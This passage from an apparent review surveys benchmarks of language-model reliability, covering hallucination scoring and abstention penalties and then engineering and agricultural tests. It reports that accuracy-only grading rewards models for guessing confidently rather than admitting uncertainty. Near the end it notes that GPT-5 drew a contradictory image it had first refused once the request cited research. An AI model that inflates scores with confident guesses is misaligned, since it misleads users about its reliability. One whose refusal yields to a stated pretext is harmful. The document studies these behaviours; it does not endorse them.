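Training after pretraining could teach a model to abstain when its best answer is unlikely to be right. According to Kalai and colleagues, the usual grading discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that is 10 percent sure of an answer can expect 0.1 points from guessing and nothing from abstaining. It would also earn nothing for asking which kind of wall the fire door is in, which is the best reply to the door question.

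Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer, while the tenth gave partial credit. One of the nine is SWE-bench, which has models repair software. Guessing does little harm there because unit tests catch bad repairs. Artificial Analysis (2025) similarly argues that models should never make up facts, but that attempts which might fail are useful when writing new features for a program. A habit of guessing that suits programming may therefore do more harm in fields where people cannot check answers as quickly.

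The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and an abstention earns 0. A model that is right with probability p can expect

p − (1 − p) × L

from answering. This is more than zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the tester sets L/(1 + L) equal to t, which gives

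L = t/(1 − t)

The table applies the rule to a model that is 60 percent sure of a torque.

| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Confidence needed (t) | Expected score at 60% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | Abstain |

The penalty for a wrong answer should depend on the harm it would do. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a made-up elevator capacity, which is more dangerous than a made-up acronym.

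### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual recall, penalises wrong answers. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six areas: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined area for science, engineering and mathematics. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The correct answer is "24.8", while "25" is graded as partially correct and "28.0" as wrong.

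With c correct, p partially correct and i incorrect answers, and a abstentions, Jackson and colleagues calculate an index:

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

A wrong answer lowers the score as much as a correct one raises it, so by the rule above, a model should answer only when it is more than 50 percent sure. The instructions to models rank admitting ignorance above a wrong answer, but don't specify how much better it is.

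In November 2025, GPT-5 answered 39 percent of the questions correctly. Its hallucination rate was 81 percent, which means it gave wrong answers to 81 percent of the other questions, or about 49 percent of all questions. Its index, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was therefore about 39 − 49 = −10. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth out of 36.

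The table compares GPT-5 with three Claude models from Anthropic. Values marked ≈ are calculated from published ones, and the last column leaves out partially correct answers.

| Model and date | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Index | Attempts that were wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, November 2025 | 39 | ≈49 | 81 | ≈−10 | ≈56 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | 36 | ≈31 | ≈49 | 4.8 | ≈46 |
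| Claude 4.5 Haiku, November 2025 | 16 | ≈22 | 26 | ≈−6 | ≈58 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67 | ≈24 | ≈73 | 43 | ≈26 |

Thin knowledge does not have to produce confident errors. Claude 4.5 Haiku had much less knowledge than GPT-5 but made fewer than half as many errors, because it declined to answer far more often. When it did answer, however, it was wrong at about the same rate as GPT-5, so its answers were no more trustworthy.

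By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the best accuracy, at 67 percent, and GPT-6 Astra had the best index, at 44 (Jackson and colleagues). Fable 5.1 still gave wrong answers to roughly three-quarters of the questions it did not answer correctly, a higher share than Claude 4.1 Opus. Its index improved because it answered more questions correctly. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1 percent, probably because it declined almost every question it could not answer.

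A high hallucination rate does not prove that a model is overconfident. A model that is 75 percent sure of every answer and right 75 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated. Under this scoring it should answer every question, which would give it an index of 50 and a hallucination rate of 100 percent. GPT-5's results are more worrying because over half of its attempts were wrong even though it could have abstained.

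Artificial Analysis has since revised the questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 drops questions that had become too easy, corrects others and adds new ones, for a total of 3,000. The index is now called the Net Score. Most models score lower on the new set, so new results cannot be compared with the earlier figures of 67 percent and 44.

The company's main ranking, which now combines nine tests, weights accuracy on AA-Omniscience at 10 percent and avoiding hallucinations at 5 percent. This weighting still discourages wild guesses. For a model with 50 percent accuracy and a 50 percent hallucination rate, one more guess raises the combined score only if it is more than about 67 percent likely to be right.

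### Calibration across fields

None of this evidence shows that models are worse calibrated in farming, machinery or building than in programming. AA-Omniscience has no area for agriculture or construction, and readers cannot compare areas using its colour-coded charts. Jackson and colleagues published a tenth of the original questions but warn that this sample is too small for reliable results on single areas or topics.

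The test does show that a model's reliability varies by area, so the most reliable model for programming may not be the most reliable for engineering. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best index in software engineering, while xAI's Grok 4 had the best in science, engineering and mathematics.

Users could see more confident errors in a practical field even if calibration were the same in every field. Suppose a model answers every question in the same assured tone but is right 90 percent of the time in programming and 60 percent in crop science. A grower will get four times as many confident errors per question as a programmer. This difference in accuracy may partly explain the common complaint that models are overconfident about practical work.

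A direct test would record a model's confidence in each answer, then compare accuracy across fields at the same level of confidence. HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, already includes a confidence score with each answer, so the method is practical.

### Patterns in engineering facts

The torque for a bolt is less arbitrary than a birthday because it depends on the bolt's diameter, strength class and lubrication, so a model can often estimate a figure it has never seen. Kalai and Vempala make a similar point about one of their examples of an arbitrary fact, what someone ate for lunch and where. They note that models might make fewer errors about people who always eat the same thing.

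Patterns like this can greatly reduce errors. In the example above, about 30 percent of questions concerned specifications missing from the corpus. If a standard torque table gave the right figure for 80 percent of them, a model that had learned the table would get only 6 percent of all questions wrong because of missing specifications.

But the remaining errors are harder to notice. They occur where a manufacturer departed from the usual figure, perhaps because the bolt goes into soft aluminium, and the model has good reason to be confident in the usual figure. Asking DeepSeek-V3 for a birthday again exposed its guess because the answer changed, but a model that has learned the standard torque will repeat it every time, even where it is wrong.

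Many practical facts are also decisions that can't be calculated from a formula. A legislature or agency sets the legal maximum dose of a pesticide, and a manufacturer chooses a service interval. Programming has such facts too. How much the singleton result matters for a field depends on its mix of facts that were decided and facts that can be calculated. A model has to distinguish the two in order to estimate only where an estimate is good enough.

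### Learning to abstain

The singleton result applies to calibrated base models, and developers can train a model further to abstain, so Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. Their simplest counterexample is a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It never hallucinates, but it does not imitate how people write, so its δ is large and the limit does not apply.

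Real models are only partly able to do this. In a 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They told the models how many points an abstention would earn, which is equivalent to setting a penalty for errors. The models abstained more as the equivalent penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

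The researchers also tried a simple safeguard: the model answered each question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. When the questions didn't mention scoring, this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44 to 14 percent of all questions, while its correct answers fell from 49 to 42 percent. The safer version scores lower on a test that counts only correct answers, which gives developers a reason not to adopt it.

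When the question included the scoring rules, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty level. When the penalty was zero, abstaining earned nothing, so the model picked the better of its two answers.

These gains suggest that models have some usable information about their own uncertainty that a single answer does not show. However, SimpleQA consists of general knowledge questions, and the safeguard only catches answers that vary. It would miss an error that the model repeats, such as giving the standard torque for a non-standard bolt both times.

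## What tests show in mechanical engineering

Written tests give little support to the claim that language models know mechanical engineering poorly. On *SuperGPQA*, DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly higher in mechanical engineering than in computer science. Leading models also did well on the much larger test described in *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5 averaged 4.48 out of 5 per answer, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 4.31 and DeepSeek V3.1 averaged 4.30.

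ERI has 57,750 questions with reference answers in nine engineering fields. The mechanical questions cover thermodynamics, fluid mechanics, heat transfer, machine design, vibrations, manufacturing, and heating and ventilation. Some require a definition or a calculation, others a design or a diagnosis. Seven models each answered more than 5,000 of them. GPT-5's average score ranged only from 4.36 in civil engineering to 4.59 in environmental engineering, and it was just 0.06 points lower on graduate questions than on undergraduate ones.

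### How ERI made its questions and grades

A small language model, GPT-5 Mini, wrote both the questions and the reference answers. GPT-5.1 rated a random tenth of them for quality, but no engineer verified the answers. Three other small models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, graded each response from 1 to 5 against its reference answer. There is no human score for comparison.

The graders differed a lot in strictness. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 0.41 points below the overall average, and Mistral Small 3 graded 0.29 points above it. That 0.70-point difference is slightly larger than the gap between GPT-5 and Mistral 7B, a far smaller model that averaged 3.81. The same graders scored all seven models, so the ranking is fairly reliable, but an average of 4.30 does not correspond to any fixed level of competence.

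Naser and colleagues defend the reference answers by arguing that strong models would contradict a wrong one and lose points. The leading models scored 3 or less on only 1.7 percent of the questions, which the researchers treat as an upper limit on the share of made-up references. This argument fails when the models share a mistake, such as giving the usual bolt torque for an unusual engine. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini come from the same company, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

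GPT-5 Mini is also unlikely to write a question about a fact it never learned. ERI is therefore reasonable evidence that leading models know the standard content of an engineering degree, but it is very little evidence of whether they know rarer facts.

### Missing knowledge or weak reasoning

A model may get an engineering problem wrong because it doesn't know a formula or because it can't apply one. *EngiBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate these causes by rewriting each problem in three ways. The first version changes the wording or the numbers to detect models that have memorised the original. The second lists the necessary formulas, constants and unit conversions before the question. The third keeps only the mathematics.

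The benchmark has more than 1,700 problems from university courses and public tests. The easier ones need a single formula, for example to find the energy a drone uses when it draws 200 watts for 30 minutes. The harder ones need several steps, for example to decide whether a battery will last for a flight that is half uphill. Two language models checked the answers, allowing an error of 2 percent, and people settled any disagreements. The table gives the average accuracy of 16 models, the newest from the first half of 2025.

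| Version of the problem | One-step problems (%) | Multi-step problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.9 | 66.6 |
| New wording or numbers | 81.5 | 61.6 |
| Knowledge added | 85.5 | 68.6 |
| Mathematics only | 89.4 | 79.2 |

Zhou and colleagues use the problems with new wording or numbers as the baseline for measuring gains, because memory helps least there. Models got 38.4 percent of the multi-step problems in this version wrong. Adding the knowledge lowered the error rate by 7.0 points, less than a fifth of the total. Reducing the problems to mathematics lowered it by another 10.6 points. With no engineering left in the problems, models still got 20.8 percent wrong, more than half the initial rate. The gain from adding the knowledge was only 2.0 points when measured from the original problems.

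Weak models gained most from the extra knowledge. Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B gained 16.6 points on the multi-step problems, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 2.4. The extra knowledge helped a lot in chemical and biological engineering, moderately in structural and physical engineering, and hardly at all in control engineering.

The mathematical version removes more than distracting context, as one of the benchmark's own examples shows. A platform 2 metres wide sinks 0.01 metres into water under a load of 60 kilograms, and the question is how long the platform is. The solver has to realise that the displaced water must weigh as much as the load. With water at 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre,

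2 × length × 0.01 × 1,000 = 60

so the platform is 3 metres long. The mathematical version only asks for the value of 60 / (2 × 0.01 × 1,000). The rewriting has already done the physics, and the model just has to divide. The gain from this version therefore mostly measures how often models fail to turn a described situation into the right equation, which is a large part of an engineer's job.

The knowledge that Zhou and colleagues added was also general, such as Ohm's law or the strength of gravity, and appears thousands of times in the training data of large models. Their result does not extend to facts like the bearing clearance of a particular pump, where supplying the figure could let a model succeed at a task it would otherwise certainly fail.

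EngiBench, unusually, has a human baseline, but only for its 43 open-ended tasks. Prize-winning competition entries and solutions by top students averaged 8.7 out of 10, compared with 7.1 for GPT-4.1, the best model. The tasks come from mathematical modelling contests. One is about scheduling the pens on a sheep farm, and another is about the tilt of a drum that eight people hold by ropes. The 1.6-point gap is therefore between a 2025 model and unusually good human modellers, and has little to do with knowledge of machines.

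### Designs that a simulation can check

Design tasks are harder to grade than calculations because many different designs can meet the same requirements. *Toward Engineering AGI*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper by Guo, Li and colleagues, introduces EngDesign, a benchmark of 101 tasks in nine areas that grades each design by simulating it. A program extracts the dimensions, settings or code from the model's answer, runs the simulation and checks the results against the requirements. Every task has a reference design that passes, so the tasks are possible, but the researchers did not measure how often human engineers succeed.

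Twelve models from 2024 and early 2025 had three attempts at each task. OpenAI's o3 did best, passing 34.4 percent of the time. In mechanical systems, o3 at its high reasoning setting did best, passing 28.6 percent of the time, and GPT-4o never passed.

Design was difficult for these models in nearly every area, including those with a lot of public code. The areas closest to software were not much easier than mechanical design. The best model passed 37.5 percent of the time in operating system design and 40 percent in computer architecture. In robotics, the best result was 69 percent. The mechanical design score of 28.6 percent comes from only seven tasks, or 6 passes in 21 attempts. A model that always solved the same two tasks would get the same score, so this is too little evidence to conclude that models are especially weak in mechanical design.

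Models did considerably better when they could use simulation results to revise their designs. On a subset of 71 tasks, o3 passed almost 60 percent after ten rounds of revision. An engineer with a good simulation can therefore give a model much the same help as a programmer with a test suite can.

Guo and colleagues also classified three models' errors by hand. Depending on the model, 31 to 33 percent of the errors came from missing engineering knowledge, 25 to 36 percent violated a requirement in the task description, and 11 to 19 percent came from applying a textbook solution without adapting it to the task. Only 6 to 9 percent were calculation errors. Missing knowledge seems to matter more here than in EngiBench, perhaps because a designer has to choose the method as well as carry it out.

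### Fluid simulations that run but are wrong

The contrast between recall and practical work is clearest in the simulation of fluid flow. *CFDLLMBench* (Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models, from 2024 and early 2025, on both. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly answered 92 percent of 90 graduate-level multiple-choice questions. The best models solved about 14 percent of 24 problems that required writing a short program to simulate a flow.

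The most practical part of the benchmark is FoamBench, in which a model must set up a complete simulation in OpenFOAM, a free program that many engineers use. A typical case needs six or seven files with 300 to 600 lines in total. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, solving 34 percent of the 110 basic cases and 25 percent of the 16 advanced ones, but it needed software that found files from similar simulations and let it retry after an error. From a single prompt, it solved fewer than 5 percent of the basic cases and fewer than 1 percent of the advanced ones.

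Most of the failures were not obvious. In the basic set, 84 percent of the simulations ran to the end but only 34 percent were accurate, so half of all cases produced results that looked finished and were wrong. The standard for accuracy was lenient, too. The researchers compared the values in the model's solution, ŷ, with those in the reference, y, using

error = Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σy²

and accepted an error of up to 10 percent. Squaring makes moderate differences look small. If every value is 30 percent too high, the error is 0.3², or 9 percent, and the solution passes.

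Some of the mistakes were about space rather than fluids. In one advanced case, a fluid flows past two square obstacles. The prompt gave their sizes and positions, but the model still built the wrong shape. A person who sketched the two squares on paper would probably have noticed the error.

### What newer models can do

Newer models do much better at a related task. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues, 2026) describes MecEng, a benchmark from August 2026. The model reads a description of a mechanism, such as a pendulum, a door hinge or a simple wind turbine, and writes Python code that simulates it. A program then checks that the simulation matches an expert's version in its parts and how they are connected, in properties such as mass and stiffness, and in how the parts move.

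The researchers tested 32 openly available models and two proprietary ones on 84 types of task. Fifty of these involve rigid parts. The other 34 involve flexible parts, whose exact shape the model must build in three dimensions before joining them. The researchers ran each type 20 times, changing the dimensions at random.

| Model | Rigid mechanisms (%) | Single flexible parts (%) | Assemblies of flexible parts (%) |
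|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.4 | 82.7 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.0 | 80.2 | 59.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.1 | 76.8 | 52.1 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 67.6 | 38.0 | 15.4 |

The assemblies look much harder than the single parts mainly because one bad part makes the whole assembly fail. An assembly needs 1.83 flexible parts on average. If Claude Opus 4.8 makes each part correctly 82.7 percent of the time, all the parts will be right in roughly 0.827^1.83, or 71 percent, of assemblies. The actual share was almost exactly that, and the model then joined the parts correctly in 92 percent of the assemblies whose parts were all right.

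Scores have risen steadily with release date. Among the open models, which were released between late 2023 and mid-2026, those from 2026 consistently did better than earlier ones. Gerstmayr and colleagues estimate that open models reach the level of proprietary ones after six to twelve months. The best models were solving nearly all the tasks in their previous benchmark, so they had to make this one harder. They suspect the models improved by getting better at following instructions and writing code, possibly helped by more training on physics and mathematics. If so, mechanical engineering has benefited from training on automatically checked answers, which developers adopted mainly for other subjects.

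No human engineers took the test, but the researchers' own mistakes allow an informal comparison. When they reviewed the tasks that the best models failed, they found errors in their descriptions and reference simulations. On the rigid mechanisms, Claude Opus 4.8 exposed about as many of these human errors as it made itself.

The strict grading may understate its ability. Its simulations moved correctly in 96.1 percent of the rigid tests, so in at least 4.7 percent of those tests the motion was right but the simulation failed another check. A wrong mass can cause this, for example, because mass doesn't affect how a body falls.

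### A table that sinks into the floor

One MecEng task shows how a model can make a mistake even when it has the knowledge it needs. The model first builds a table with the centre of the tabletop at height zero. It then has to place the table on the floor, which is also at height zero, and put a load on the table.

Suppose the legs are 700 millimetres long and the top is 40 millimetres thick. (The benchmark varies these numbers.) The underside of the top is 20 millimetres below its centre, and the feet are another 700 below that, at −720. The model therefore has to raise the table by

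leg length + half the thickness of the top = 700 + 20 = 720 millimetres

Many models raised the table by only 700 millimetres, the length of the legs, which leaves the feet 20 millimetres below the floor. That answer would be correct if height zero were at the underside of the tabletop. On average, models got the table itself right more than half the time but completed the whole task only 32.5 percent of the time.

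In this task, the model has to keep track of where the table is, which a person does by looking at it. It doesn't need rare facts, because it has the dimensions and the sum is trivial. Claude Opus 4.8 had similar trouble with a bearing block that needed a bevel on particular edges. It never succeeded, apparently because it could not reliably identify those edges.

MecEng also provides little evidence about stored knowledge, because its descriptions give every dimension and material, and the testing software supplies instructions for the simulator. A score of 91 percent means that a language model can usually turn a complete description into a correct mechanical model. In practice, engineers often have to find missing information before they have a complete description.

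### Mechanical drawings

Mechanics and machinists work from drawings, but most of these tests use only text. EngiBench left out problems that depend on images, and the MecEng tasks are written descriptions. In EngDesign, 23 of the 101 tasks include an image.

There is little evidence on drawings, and it is less favourable than the evidence on text. Naser and colleagues summarise SoM-1K, a set of standard problems on the strength of materials. Models had difficulty interpreting the diagrams and sometimes did better with an expert's written description instead, which suggests that they could do the mechanics but misread the diagrams. DesignQA, a 2024 test based on the rules of a student racing-car competition, also found that the models of that time had difficulty with engineering drawings. Models have improved a lot since then, so neither result is a good guide to how well they read drawings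 now.

### Repair, machining and maintenance

There is far less evidence about the knowledge people use in a workshop. None of these benchmarks requires a model to repair a machine, choose cutting speeds for a lathe and check the finished part, or plan the maintenance of real equipment. FDM-Bench, which Guo and colleagues cite, covers 3D printing, but that is one of the newest workshop processes and one of the closest to computing.

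ERI is the test closest to repair work, because a seventh of its questions are about troubleshooting. A good answer has to list possible causes and suggest checks that would distinguish between them. GPT-5 must have averaged above about 4.2 on these questions, because that was its average on design questions, where every model did worst. But the graders could only judge whether a diagnosis agreed with GPT-5 Mini's answer, not whether acting on it would have fixed the problem.

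When a pump starts to vibrate, a leading model can probably list the usual causes, such as a worn bearing, a bent shaft or poor alignment, because textbooks cover them. To find the actual cause, the model has to specify the right measurements and someone has to take them. The repair may then depend on a clearance that appears only in the manufacturer's manual. Existing tests provide good evidence that a model can list the causes correctly, but almost no evidence that it can give the right clearance.

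A proper test could use machines with known faults. The model would request measurements one at a time, and a mechanic would report the readings. The score would depend on whether the model found the fault, how many checks it needed, and whether it indicated when it lacked a figure from the manual. Experienced mechanics would diagnose the same machines under the same rules as a human baseline. This would be slower and more expensive than a set of written questions, which may be one reason programming has so many more tests than repair.

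## What tests show in agriculture

The right amount of fertiliser for rice depends on the variety, soil, season and previous crop, so it can differ between neighbouring fields, whereas a pump has the same bearing clearance wherever it runs. The choice of pesticide depends on the local pests and the law, because farmers may use a product only where the government has registered it for their crop. A statement that is true of rice in general can therefore be wrong advice for a particular farmer.

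### How a correct rate becomes wrong advice

Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, give an example of specific advice for rice: apply 120 kilograms of urea per hectare, in two equal doses 21 and 45 days after transplanting. Urea is 46 percent nitrogen, so this supplies about 55 kilograms of nitrogen. A simple formula for the rate is

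urea = (nitrogen the crop needs − nitrogen the soil supplies) / 0.46

Suppose the crop needs 100 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare and the soil supplies 45. The formula gives 120 kilograms of urea. If the next field grew beans last season and its soil supplies 75 kilograms, the same crop needs only 54 kilograms of urea. (The nitrogen figures are invented, and the formula ignores losses to air and water.) The usual advice would more than double the correct rate on the second field, and the surplus could weaken the stems or wash into a stream. The dates can be wrong too, since a variety that ripens early reaches each stage of growth sooner.

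Singh and colleagues at Digital Green, whose chat service advises farmers in India, Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria, found that basic principles such as the balance of nutrients transfer well between countries. Advice on rice pests, however, differs substantially between the Indian state of Bihar and western Kenya because the pests and regulations differ. The European Union decided in 2004 to withdraw atrazine, a weedkiller that American maize growers have long used, so advice to spray it on maize, which would be routine in Iowa, would be illegal to follow in France.

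### Exam questions

The largest exam-style test is *AgriEval* (2025), which uses Chinese-language questions from university exams and coursework. It has 14,697 multiple-choice questions, including true-or-false questions and some with several right answers, and 2,167 open-ended ones. The questions cover six categories and 29 subcategories, such as plant protection and tea science. Each question with a single answer has seven options, to make guessing harder. GPT-4 wrote the extra wrong options, and agricultural experts checked them.

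The developers tested 51 models from 2025 and earlier. The average score on the multiple-choice questions was 41.3 percent. Alibaba's Qwen-Plus did best.

| Category | Qwen-Plus (%) | DeepSeek-V3 (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant production | 64.0 | 57.7 | 51.0 |
| Animal science | 62.9 | 57.3 | 48.3 |
| Traditional Chinese herbology | 61.5 | 52.2 | 41.3 |
| Grass science | 59.2 | 68.5 | 48.5 |
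| Aquaculture | 57.5 | 56.9 | 46.5 |
| Forestry | 55.2 | 52.5 | 42.6 |
| All questions | 63.2 | 57.4 | 50.0 |

The questions behind these scores are also hard for people. Three agricultural experts with PhDs answered 1,500 of them and averaged 70.6 percent, only 4.8 points more than the best model. Each expert did worse outside their own specialism. The best model was therefore close to a specialist across agriculture as a whole, though not necessarily in the specialist's own subject.

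GPT-4o scored lowest on calculation (42 percent) and genetics (43 percent), and highest on judging a crop's condition from a description (73 percent). The main test told models to answer without working through the problem, which probably understates their ability to calculate. When GPT-4o mini worked step by step, its calculation score rose from 29 to 41 percent, but its overall score fell from 48 to 43 percent. Shuffling the answer options lowered accuracy by 7 points on average, because models tend to choose options near the top of the list.

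The developers classified 200 of GPT-4o mini's errors by hand and attributed most to facts the model did not know and only 8 percent to misunderstanding the question. Missing knowledge seems to matter more in agriculture than in EngiBench's engineering problems, where supplying it removed few errors.

Retrieving passages from Chinese Wikipedia for the models raised their accuracy by only about 4 points on average on a sample of 1,000 questions, with the smallest models gaining most. A general encyclopedia is a poor substitute for an agronomy textbook or a local growing guide, so this result does not show how much those sources would help.

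### The same models on Chinese and Indian farming

Models have done much better on Indian exams. *BhashaBench V1* (Devane, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) collects questions with at most four options each from Indian government and professional exams in four subjects. GPT-4o scored 73.5 percent in agriculture, close to its 76.5 percent in law and far above its 55.0 percent in finance. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 72.7 percent in agriculture and 91.6 percent in agricultural biotechnology. The test has no programming section, but its results don't suggest that farming is an especially weak subject for these models.

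Comparing the two exams also gives some evidence that models know one country's farming better than another's.

| Farming exam | GPT-4o (%) | DeepSeek-V3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, in Chinese | 50.0 | 57.4 |
| Indian, in English | 75.3 | 62.9 |
| Indian, in Hindi | 65.2 | 45.0 |

DeepSeek-V3 scored 7 points higher than GPT-4o on Chinese farming but 12 points lower on Indian farming, even when the questions were in English. The most plausible explanation is that DeepSeek-V3's training text covered China better than India, but DeepSeek has not published that text. General ability is unlikely to explain the reversal, because DeepSeek-V3 beat GPT-4o on the Indian finance exam, where many questions need calculation. It was well behind in Indian law, which varies by country as farming does. The reversal also supports the suspicion that *SuperGPQA*'s Chinese textbooks lowered American models'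 agriculture scores.

This comparison doesn't measure how much published guidance each place has. For a direct test, researchers could ask equivalent questions about regions with many growing guides and regions with few, and have local agronomists grade the answers.

### Advice that agronomists graded

Farmers need complete answers, which multiple-choice exams don't test. For *Towards Large Reasoning Models for Agriculture*, Zaremehrjerdi, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) had ten advanced graduate students in agronomy grade 200 free-text answers from DeepSeek-R1. A typical question in the paper is what to do about knotweed in a Colorado barley field in September. The graders spent 30 to 60 minutes on each answer and could not use AI.

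Of the 200 answers, 143 were judged correct and 57 incorrect. More than a quarter of the incorrect answers had been cut off before the end, which is weak evidence about what the model knows. About 55 percent of the incorrect answers, or roughly 16 percent of all the answers, were factually wrong.

Many of the mistakes came from ignoring local conditions. The most common was recommending fertiliser or pesticide without a soil test, which made up 14 percent of the error patterns the graders recorded. Another 12 percent were assumptions about details the model should have asked for. Misjudging a crop's life cycle or its suitability for the region accounted for 10 percent, poor timing for 9 percent, and outdated or banned chemicals for 7 percent.

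The same researchers then turned 100 good answers into a benchmark called AgReason, on which models scored much lower. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, passing 36 percent of the questions. OpenAI's o1 passed 20 percent and GPT-4o only 5 percent. The low scores partly reflect the strict pass mark. A language model splits each answer into statements and compares them with the reference answer. Precision P is the share of the statements that match the reference, and recall R is the share of the reference's facts that appear in the answer. The two combine into

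F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and an answer passes if its F1 score is at least 0.8. Gemini averaged a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.78, which gives an F1 score of about 0.75, so a typical answer just missed the pass mark.

A correct statement also lowers precision if it is missing from the reference, just as a false one does. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reference answers and the experts revised them, but other good answers may exist. The 36 percent is therefore the share of answers that closely matched one complete set of advice. The share that a farmer could safely follow may be much higher.

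### Vague advice and false advice

A model's advice to "apply fertilizer appropriately" isn't false, but a farmer can't tell from it how much to buy. Singh and colleagues measured vagueness and falsehood separately. Agricultural experts wrote or corrected answers to questions from farmers in Bihar, and the researchers broke each answer into single facts, about nine per answer. They checked how many of these facts appeared in the models' answers to 1,197 test questions.

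GPT-4o's answers included 28.5 percent of the facts in the experts' answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro included 42.1 percent, the most of any model without extra training on farming. About 65 percent of GPT-4o's statements matched the experts' facts, but the rest were not necessarily wrong, since the experts' answers did not include everything true.

Outright contradictions were much rarer. On 200 questions about pesticides, the models without extra training contradicted the experts in 3.2 percent of cases, or about six. At most two cases involved a dose error of more than double the recommended amount. These models, from 2025 and earlier, mostly failed by leaving things out, which can also do harm if the missing detail is the dose or a safety precaution.

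Two serious errors in 200 questions is a rate of 1 percent, but with a sample this small, the true rate could be as high as about 3.6 percent. Even at 1 percent, a service that answered 100,000 pesticide questions would give about 1,000 seriously wrong doses.

Doses are at least easier to check than most farm advice. The experts in Bihar agreed with each other on more than 90 percent of quantities such as doses, but less often on things like timing or the choice between organic and chemical methods. A program can also compare a dose with the permitted range. *KrishokTech* (2026) describes an advice system for Bengali speakers that includes such a checker. The checker missed 4 of the 118 dose errors that its developers had planted.

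Seasonal advice is harder to reduce to fixed facts. After Singh and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini further on the experts' facts, it did best on irrigation, where recommendations are fairly standard, with an average F1 score of 61 percent. It scored lowest, at 45 percent, on when to harvest, because the right date depends on the variety, the weather and the market.

### Diagnosing crops from photographs

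Farmers often have a photograph of a sick plant but no name for the problem. *Hallucination Behavior in Multimodal LLMs Across Agricultural Image Interpretation and Generation Tasks* (Ghose, Bashir and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four small, openly available models could tell healthy tomato leaves from diseased ones, all of which had bacterial spot. In a second round, the models first received one example of each kind of leaf.

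| Model | Correct without examples (%) | Correct with examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 75.5 | 78.1 |
| Gemma 3 | 75.2 | 86.8 |
| LLaVA | 72.5 | 77.1 |
| MiniCPM-V | 63.0 | 68.3 |

Giving Gemma two example photographs removed almost half of its errors, so part of the problem was that it lacked information about what to look for. The models called some diseased leaves healthy, which delays treatment, and some healthy leaves diseased, which leads to needless spraying. Ghose and colleagues do not give a separate rate for each mistake.

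When disease is rare, most of a model's alarms can be false. Suppose a farmer photographs 1,000 leaves, of which 40 are diseased, and the model is right 75 percent of the time on both diseased and healthy leaves. It will flag 30 diseased leaves and 240 healthy ones, so nearly nine in ten flagged leaves will be healthy.

A second test, on strawberries, shows that models can err in different directions. Half of the 100 photographs showed fruit. Qwen classified 55 percent of the photographs correctly, with an F1 score of 0.40, and LLaVA classified 58 percent correctly, with an F1 score of 0.61. These figures imply that Qwen missed the fruit in about 70 percent of the photographs that showed it, while LLaVA reported fruit in about half of those without any.

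Ghose and colleagues also tested larger models, but only on drawing. They asked for 50 biologically impossible pictures, such as a disease-free strawberry covered in mildew. GPT-5 drew 64 percent of them, and 91 percent when the request mentioned research. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 28 and 45 percent. These rates measure how readily a model follows a contradictory request more than its knowledge of plants. GPT-5 at first refused to draw the strawberry because the request was contradictory, then drew it once the request included a reason.

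### Consultations with newer models

Newer tests let a model gather evidence before it gives advice. *AgriGym* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses real consultations, each with a grower's question, photographs and an expert's reply. The model can enlarge part of a photograph, search a collection of agricultural facts and similar cases, or look up possible causes. GPT-4o then scores the model's advice from 0 to 4 on how closely it agrees with the expert's reply.

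Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2026, scored 2.63. GPT-4o scored 1.70, and the best open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 1.72. Gemini also needed fewer steps, an average of 2.5 against GPT-4o's 3.7. Its lead suggests that agricultural advice has improved along with general ability, but its score is still only two-thirds of the maximum.

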